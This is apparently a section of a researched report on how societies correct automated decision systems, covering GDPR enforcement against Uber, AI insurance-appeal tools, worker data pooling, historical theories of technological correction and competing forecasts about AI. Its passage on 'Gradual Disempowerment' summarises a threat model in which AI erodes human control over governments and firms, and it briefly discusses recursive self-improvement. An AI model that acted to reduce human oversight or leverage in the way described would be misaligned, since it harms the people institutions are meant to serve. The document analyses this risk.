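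### What regulators have enforced

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 is the €824,990,000 fine that the Dutch regulator imposed on Uber in August 2026. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 French drivers who had lost access to Uber. It then moved to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters.

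Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed the accounts of drivers whose ratings stayed low, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the board of European data protection regulators. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's account, refers to the "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch data protection authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the process.

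Uber has appealed. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reports that a spokesperson called the fine disproportionate and said the company's policies include human reviews. Uber had stopped the violations by the time of the decision, so the fine does more to punish past conduct than to get any driver a human decision. The money goes to the Dutch state, and drivers who want compensation for lost earnings must claim it separately. The authority has not published how many drivers the software suspended.

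The fine is about 46% of the legal maximum of 4% of worldwide turnover, a serious amount even for Uber. But it came six years after the complaint and may not survive the appeal. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018 had been annulled in court or were being contested. The Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023. A company deciding whether to pay for human reviewers might reasonably think its chance of a fine is small.

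Some smaller cases more closely resemble the refused loan. In 2023 Berlin's regulator fined a bank €300,000 after its software rejected a credit card application from a man with a good credit record and a high income. The bank gave him only general information about its scoring and would not tell him why he was rejected. In 2025 Hamburg's regulator fined another financial company €492,000 for failing to explain similar refusals. Both fines were for the lack of an explanation, and the regulators did not have to decide whether the applicants should have been given cards.

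Since the *SCHUFA* ruling, authorities have also begun to act against the scores themselves. PPC Land reports that Austria's regulator found certain automated credit indicators unlawful in September 2025, and that a German court ordered SCHUFA two months later to explain individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes. The American clinician laws are newer, and no public count exists of denials that a state has found unlawful because software made them.

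### Software that writes insurance appeals

Patients who can't wait for a regulator can now use software to help them appeal an insurer's decision. Writing an appeal can take hours, and the patient, who may be seriously ill, has to find the insurer's rules and the medical evidence. Fight Health Insurance, a free tool that the software engineer Holden Karau launched in 2024, uses a language model to do most of this work. Claimable, a company that started the same year with appeals over migraine and autoimmune drugs, charges about $40 per appeal.

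The tools work in roughly the same way. The patient uploads the refusal letter and describes the illness and earlier treatments. The software identifies the insurer's stated reason and looks for guidelines, studies and policy terms that counter it. For example, if the insurer refused a migraine drug because the patient had not first tried two cheaper ones, the draft letter can list both drugs, when the patient took them and the side effects that made her stop, then cite the clause that allows an exception. The patient checks the letter and sends it. Checking matters because a language model can invent a study, and a false citation gives the insurer an easy reason to dismiss the appeal.

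Claimable has put its success rate at around 80%. That is well above the 44% for marketplace insurance, but about the same as the rate for Medicare Advantage, where most people had no such tool. The company also chose to start with a few conditions with good evidence available. Without comparing similar appeals written with and without the software, nobody can say how much the letters improve a patient's chances. The tools may well do more good by persuading people to appeal at all, but nobody has measured that effect either.

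If more patients appealed, insurers would also have to hire reviewers or spend less time on each appeal. Suppose an insurer refuses 100,000 claims and patients appeal 1% of them. If the insurer reverses its decision in 44% of those 1,000 appeals, 440 patients win. If software raised the appeal rate to 10% and the success rate fell to 30% because the added cases were weaker, 3,000 patients would win. But reviewing 10,000 appeals at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours instead of 250, so if the insurer hired nobody, its reviewers would have only a minute and a half for each appeal.

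An insurer in that position could use its own software to read the appeals and draft replies, so that two programs would exchange letters and a doctor would sign the last one. It could demand more documents or rewrite its policies to close the gaps used in the appeals. It might also refuse fewer claims, once a doubtful refusal was likely to lead to a proper review. How insurers respond probably depends on whether someone outside the company makes the final decision.

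American patients who lose an internal appeal over medical necessity can usually ask for an external review, whose decision binds the insurer. California's regulator reports that about 70% of patients who apply get the treatment, either because the reviewer overrules the insurer or because the insurer reverses its denial before the review is decided. The insurer can't automate this stage, and software that helps patients reach it seems more valuable than software that only writes a better first appeal letter.

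### Workers who pool their data

Machinists regained some control by programming at the machine, but only where managers allowed it. Platform workers have built tools that don't need the company's permission, because each worker already has some of the evidence about how pay is set. By comparing their payments, several hundred couriers can work out whether low pay is bad luck or the result of a new formula, which a single courier can't do alone.

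In 2020 workers for Shipt, an American grocery delivery company, suspected that a new algorithm had cut their pay. The old formula, which was public, paid $5 plus 7.5% of the value of the order. Dan Calacci, a researcher at MIT, worked with the organiser Willy Solis to build a calculator that workers could use by text message. A worker sent a screenshot of a payment, and the program compared the figures with the old formula. An $80 order used to pay $11, so a payment of $9.50 meant a cut of 14%. Across several thousand deliveries, about 40% of the workers who took part were earning at least 10% less than before.

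Workers who suspected a pay cut were presumably more likely to send screenshots, so the share of all Shipt workers whose pay was cut may have been lower. Workers could still use the calculator to refute any claim that nobody had lost money, and to see individual pay changes that an average would hide, but they could not use it to change the formula.

European workers can get richer data because the GDPR entitles them to a copy of what a company holds about them, generally within a month. Worker Info Exchange, a British organisation founded by a former Uber driver, helps drivers make these requests and combines the files. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a University of Oxford study by Binns, Stein and colleagues, used data from 258 British drivers, covering about 1.5 million trips. It found that after Uber introduced variable pricing in 2023, the company's median share of the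 fare rose from about 25% to 29%, and on some trips its share exceeded 50%. These drivers were also volunteers, but the researchers could follow the same people before and after the change, so the result is less likely to be due to who took part.

The same requests helped drivers contest dismissals. Worker Info Exchange supported several drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam after the company accused them of fraud and closed their accounts. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the court of appeal decided that this human involvement had been little more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to explain the decisions. A lower court later imposed a penalty of €584,000 because Uber had not fully complied. The drivers had used their right of access to their data to show that Uber had denied them their right to a human decision. Nobody collects the results of such cases, so it is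 unknown how many drivers have got their accounts back this way.

Platforms can respond by sending data in formats that are hard to combine, or by withholding some of it as a trade secret. They can also calculate pay separately for each worker and trip, so that there is no single formula to reconstruct. In 2021 Uber tried using trademark law against UberCheats, a browser extension that compared the distance a courier had travelled with the distance Uber had paid for. Google removed the extension from its store after Uber complained about the name, and restored it when the developer appealed.

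Where it applies, the Platform Work Directive should make it easier for workers to pool their data. Workers can take their data with them, including their ratings, and their representatives can call in an expert to examine the software. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for the expert.

The Digital Omnibus could make it harder for drivers to obtain and pool their data. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse a request for data if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. That might include a driver who wants to check her pay or prepare a lawsuit. The Council's June 2026 note kept the idea of new criteria for "excessive" requests. Some governments also wanted to let an organisation refuse if it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was excessive, but the presidency objected that this would affect people's ability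 to use their rights. If the final law lets platforms treat a coordinated request from several hundred drivers as excessive, platforms could stop drivers from pooling their data even if Article 22 stayed the same.

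## Theories and forecasts: whether corrections will come for AI decision systems

Many of the new rights to a human decision are too recent to show how much discretion they will restore. Historians and economists have offered broader explanations of why societies restrain some technologies and not others. The older cases help to test these explanations and to judge two opposed forecasts about AI, although AI differs from earlier technologies in ways that could make corrections harder or easier.

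### Four theories of how corrections happen

The economic historian Karl Polanyi gave the most hopeful explanation in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He argued that nineteenth-century governments tried to run society as a market in which labour was a commodity like any other. England's new Poor Law of 1834, for example, restricted relief outside the workhouse to push the poor into waged work. The damage led to what Polanyi called a double movement, in which markets spread while people who otherwise disagreed pressed for protection from them. Victorian England, Bismarck's Prussia and the French Third Republic had very different politics, yet all three turned from free trade to laws on public health and factory conditions without anyone coordinating the change.

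Polanyi's theory implies that automated decisions that do enough damage to people's lives will prompt protective measures from several sources. The stopwatch ban fits this prediction, but the Post Office's Horizon software fits it badly. Horizon ruined hundreds of people, who waited about 20 years for a court to find that it could have caused the shortfalls in their accounts. Polanyi's examples were mostly harms that whole towns suffered together, whereas many sub-postmasters thought they were the only ones affected. The theory can still be defended, because Parliament quashed the convictions in 2024 and Polanyi set no deadline, but without a deadline it is of little use for predicting when a correction will come.

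David Collingridge was less hopeful. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its social effects. Once the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded that change is "expensive, difficult and time-consuming". One of his cases was lead in petrol. Refineries and engine makers had designed around it before the evidence of harm was strong. He advised governments to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and undo cheaply.

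Robodebt contradicts half of Collingridge's argument. He thought the knowledge needed to stop a harmful technology would come too late, but officials went ahead with Robodebt after government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging people's income might be unlawful. Stopping the scheme before it began would have cost only the expected savings. Stopping it later was expensive, as he would have predicted, because the government owed repayments to hundreds of thousands of people.

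The historian Thomas Hughes's 1994 essay *Technological Momentum* argues that society can shape a small technological system fairly easily. As the system grows, it acquires trained staff, dependent organisations and equipment with no other use, and it increasingly shapes society instead. For example, during the First World War the US government began a dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to power the production of explosives. The war ended before the dam was finished, and politicians argued for years about what to do with it, until it became part of a regional power programme in the 1930s.

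Hughes meant momentum as a middle position between technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt, and the view that society shapes technology throughout. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) argues that public debate about AI is closer to determinism. Its main example is Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a shorter working week and higher taxes on the wealthy but describes AI as a force acting on society from outside. Such a belief can be self-fulfilling, because an agency that thinks automation is inevitable has little reason to keep the staff who could do the work without it.

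Numerical control had plenty of momentum, with Air Force money and offices full of programmers. Once the machine's control contained a small computer, some plants let operators program at the machine, although Hughes's theory suggests that programming would stay in the programmers' offices. The division of labour around the programmed machine tool was easier to change than the tool itself, which remained as entrenched as ever.

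In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that workers seldom benefit from new technology automatically. In early industrial Britain, machines raised output for decades while wages barely rose. Conditions improved substantially only after workers gained unions, factory laws and the vote. Acemoglu and Johnson call this organised ability to resist employers and owners "countervailing power", and they think AI will serve most people only if someone rebuilds it.

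Organised workers can win back discretion, as the operators at Kongsberg did with a union that hired its own researchers. But they will use their power for what they want most, which may not be discretion. The miners' union at Rushton helped to set up the self-directing section, but the miners voted against extending it, partly because many distrusted the company and resented the teams' higher pay. Organisation is also not always necessary. Car owners got rid of the interlock requirement mostly by writing to Congress.

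These theories overlap with the five conditions, including a coalition and a workable alternative, that Pi and colleagues found in recent disputes. None of the theories includes a time frame for corrections, and the forecasts about AI differ mainly on time and leverage.

### The optimistic forecast: adoption is slow

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the best-known optimistic forecast. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish four stages, each with its own limit on speed: inventing a method, such as the language model; building products with it; people deciding to use those products; and the products spreading through the economy.

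Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the last stage with the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they rearranged the building around small motors on separate machines.

The forecast rests on two further premises. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, write that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, so organisations and governments have many chances to intervene after a laboratory develops it. They also argue that many limits on AI come from regulation and the habits of organisations, and that a better model cannot remove these limits.

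They warn against confusing access to AI with use of it. OpenAI could offer its "thinking" models to hundreds of millions of people at once, but almost a year later fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

These averages can hide sudden changes within a single agency. Michigan turned fraud determinations over to MiDAS in October 2013, and Arkansas stopped letting nurses decide care hours in January 2016. A technology can take thirty years to spread through the economy by a series of such sudden switches. Slow diffusion gives legislators time to learn from the first agencies to switch, but it does little to help claimants at an agency that switches within a month.

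Time also helps only if someone uses it. The Post Office had two decades to investigate Horizon. Robodebt passed through several points where Narayanan and Kapoor would expect institutions to intervene, including legal advice, a cabinet decision and tribunal hearings, but still ran for more than four years.

### Replies and revisions

Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances explosively. He replied that the main disagreement was over recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that such systems would still face the same obstacles outside the software. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, disputes their measures of adoption, including an estimate that people used generative AI for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

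Scholars of technology also disagree. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians that people were taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". A few days later, Watters (2026) rejected the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators.

According to a legal scholar's review at Jotwell, the forecast implies that if nobody can yet tell what advanced AI will do, safety laws passed now would probably address the wrong problems. This is the early ignorance Collingridge described, and it is a reasonable worry about superintelligence, but a much weaker argument for waiting to regulate automated decisions about people. Agencies have made such decisions for half a century, and some of the faults have hardly changed. Shattuck was already describing benefit cuts based on unverified matches in 1984.

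Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their forecast. In the 2025 guide, they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, though they conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) moved this qualification into the main argument, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity.

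In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards AI self-improvement, among other things. They still expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI. But they now say that adapting will take "dramatic institutional change", and they criticise people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed. In this view, slow adoption alone gives no protection, because institutions must also use the time to reform.

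### The pessimistic forecast: institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that institutions will keep responding to people at all. Their argument does not need a sudden takeover or any plot by machines. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they cannot function without human work. Labour earns about 60% of American GDP. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
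2. Earlier machines replaced people in narrow tasks, and workers moved to others. AI may replace them in nearly all thinking work, including the new jobs they would have moved to.
3. Companies and states that insist on close human control will lose ground to competitors that don't.
4. As more income and tax revenue come from AI, people lose both their bargaining power and the government's main reason to listen to them.

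Kulveit and colleagues cite Lipsky's work on street-level bureaucrats and note that people use judgement when they apply laws. An official can decline to apply a rule harshly, and a soldier can refuse an order, but a government that automates both jobs no longer has to worry about either refusal.

Their closest historical parallel is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and tends to be less accountable to its citizens. They add that redistribution might not solve the problem, because if a government pays everyone an income from AI profits, people depend on the state more than it depends on them.

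Norway complicates the parallel with oil states because it has drawn large oil revenues since the 1970s and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong parties, unions and courts. Established institutions can apparently survive for decades after a government becomes less dependent on its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needed its people's labour, so its example doesn't show whether those institutions would survive if the government needed neither.

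The correction cases give the forecast mixed support. The Watertown moulders could stop work, and the car owners were a large part of the electorate. But the people who challenged Robodebt and the Arkansas algorithm had little economic leverage. Governments lost because courts applied existing law, regardless of whether the state needed the claimants' labour or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that a state obeys its courts partly because it still needs the cooperation of its population.

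Kulveit and colleagues foresee most people ending up in something like the position of benefit claimants, who receive money from a state that doesn't depend much on their work. Claimants did get corrections, but usually after years, and often through better procedures instead of the return of decisions to people. If the forecast is right about labour, more people will have to rely on corrections like these.

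Kulveit and colleagues made the same case in *Position* (2025), a conference version whose full title includes "existential risk". They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome, and they propose measuring it, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It argues that both assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while human influence declines, when a society losing control of its institutions might also disrupt the investment and research that AI depends on. Other critics argue that people may have had less control in the past than the forecast supposes, since even a large majority of voters often can't make a government do a specific thing quickly.

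The two forecasts differ most over competition. Narayanan and Kapoor expect law and organisational habit to go on limiting AI, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken those limits. For automated decisions, which forecast holds probably depends on the institution. A delivery platform that pays people to review suspensions has higher costs than one that doesn't. A benefits agency has no rivals, but its government may want savings, as Australia's did from Robodebt. A law that binds every platform equally removes the competitive disadvantage of employing reviewers, but it doesn't ease the budget pressure on an agency.

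### Thirteen doublings in four years

The most obvious difference between AI and the earlier technologies is how quickly it is improving. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, tracks this using a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

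Robodebt's correction lag was a little over four years. If the METR time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double 13.3 times in 48 months and grow about 10,000-fold. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, so after four years the figure would be around 280,000 hours, or 140 years of full-time work. Nobody has a test with tasks that long, so the result is better read as a sign of how quickly the trend would become impossible to check.

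The number of doublings depends heavily on the trend chosen. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time over its full record at about 196 days, which would give only seven doublings in four years. Errors in measuring how long the tasks take people matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertain human times and failed human attempts, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 10% change either way would give between 12 and 15 doublings in four years. The time horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3, but at this pace that is only about four months of progress.

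Some doublings of an AI system's time horizon are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

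More importantly, the comparison is between AI capability and institutional delay. METR chose its tasks to capture skills in software engineering and research, and the trend does not measure how many agencies use AI or how many people's cases AI decides. Assessing a routine benefit claim may take an official less than an hour, so software has long been able to produce an answer. Robodebt's central calculation was a division by 26. The harm done by Robodebt and Horizon did not depend on advances in AI research.

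A 50% success rate would also be useless to an agency that has to get nearly every case right. Some decisions about people need judgement that can't be checked automatically, and models are weaker at such tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. They asked expert reviewers to assess research papers written by AI agents, and the reviewers rejected the papers.

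Rapid progress could still affect corrections because it brings longer jobs within reach of software. These include fraud investigations that take an official several days of interviews and document checks. Until now, the length of such work has partly protected it from automation.

Frequent changes to software could make a legal victory obsolete. Arkansas introduced a different system the year after the final court ruling on its first one. If an agency updates its model several times during a four-year lawsuit, the judgment may concern software it no longer uses. Rules about procedure last longer. The 1988 duty to verify a computer match before cutting a benefit still applies, although agencies have replaced the computers many times.

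### Skills, suppliers and advice

A return to human decisions requires people who can make them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these skills can begin to disappear before automation starts, because employers and students stop investing in a skill once they expect software to take it over. Suppose an agency stops hiring caseworkers for this reason and 8% of those remaining leave each year. It would have 72% of its original caseworkers after four years, 40% after eleven years (the time it took to correct data matching), and 11% after 26 years (about as long as English courts have presumed that computers work properly).

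People who stay involved probably keep more of their skill. Federal judges kept hearing defendants and weighing evidence during the 17 years of mandatory sentencing guidelines, after which they regained their discretion. Machinists watched the machine cut even when someone else had written the program. When an agency's software settles cases without any official, nobody stays involved in this way, so a modest human role may be worth preserving partly because it makes a later correction possible.

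Dependence on a supplier is an older problem. Houston could not explain its teachers' scores because SAS kept the method secret, and Fujitsu held the error records that sub-postmasters needed. A few companies now make the most capable AI models, so many agencies and firms could rely on the same one. If three lenders each wrongly refuse one good applicant in ten and their errors are independent, all three will refuse one good applicant in 1,000. If they use the same model and it makes the same mistakes for each, all three will refuse one in ten.

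A shared model also has an advantage, because one successful challenge can affect everyone who uses it. The *SCHUFA* ruling affected every German bank that relied heavily on SCHUFA's scores. An agency that rents a general model may also be able to switch suppliers more easily than the Dutch tax authority could replace decades of its own tangled code. How easily it can switch will depend on the contract, particularly on whether the agency keeps its own records, instructions and test cases.

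AI may also come to advise the people who are supposed to correct it. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Reviewers might then need more AI to understand the decisions they are reviewing. In September 2025, Albania's government went a symbolic step further and appointed an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement. Diella began as a chatbot for online government services, and Microsoft helped build it on OpenAI's models.

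Human advice does not always prevent bad decisions, and a legal warning about Robodebt was disregarded. An AI adviser might have repeated that warning every time a minister asked. The greater danger is that a benefits agency and its auditor who use the same model may misread a statute in the same way, so the audit will find nothing wrong. The Seventh Circuit struck down the 2010 rule on truck recorders after reading the statute independently and finding that the regulator had confused harassment with privacy. An auditor could preserve that independence by having people decide a random sample of cases before they see any model's recommendation.

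### AI on the claimant's side

None of the earlier technologies gave much help to the people they constrained. A workmate did use a stopwatch to check Merrick's figures, but a stopwatch could not help a moulder write a petition. Language models can draft appeals, and patients already use tools that do this for insurance. People could therefore use AI to contest automated decisions, including those made by other AI systems.

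A Robodebt claimant could have photographed the debt notice and a few payslips, then used a model to find that the department had assigned A$1,000 of income to fortnights in which she earned nothing. She could also have used it to draft a letter asking for the legal basis for the debt. That would have spared her much of the work and perhaps kept her from suspecting that the mistake was hers.

More appeals produced with AI might not have stopped the robodebt scheme. Tribunals were already rejecting debts calculated by averaging income, but their rulings corrected only about 0.05% of the scheme's errors. With ten times as many successful appeals, about 99.5% of the errors would still have stood. The appeals would have had more effect if claimants' lawyers could have collected the decisions and presented the pattern to a higher court, a task that AI also makes easier.

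Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields as competitive as law, each side may use its productivity gains from AI against the other, without much benefit to society. But government departments and insurers already have lawyers, while most claimants have none, so the first competent draft is probably worth more to the claimant.

The law may limit AI help with appeals. Kapoor and colleagues argue that bans on legal advice from AI protect existing professions and harm the public. Such bans have a purpose, since bad advice can lead someone to miss a deadline or admit to something untrue. But they do the most harm to people who, without AI, would realistically get no advice at all. A legislature could instead allow AI help with benefit and insurance appeals and make the provider liable for serious errors.

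Better advice also can't replace missing evidence. A model could help a sub-postmaster search thousands of Horizon error records in an afternoon, but only after the Post Office had handed them over.
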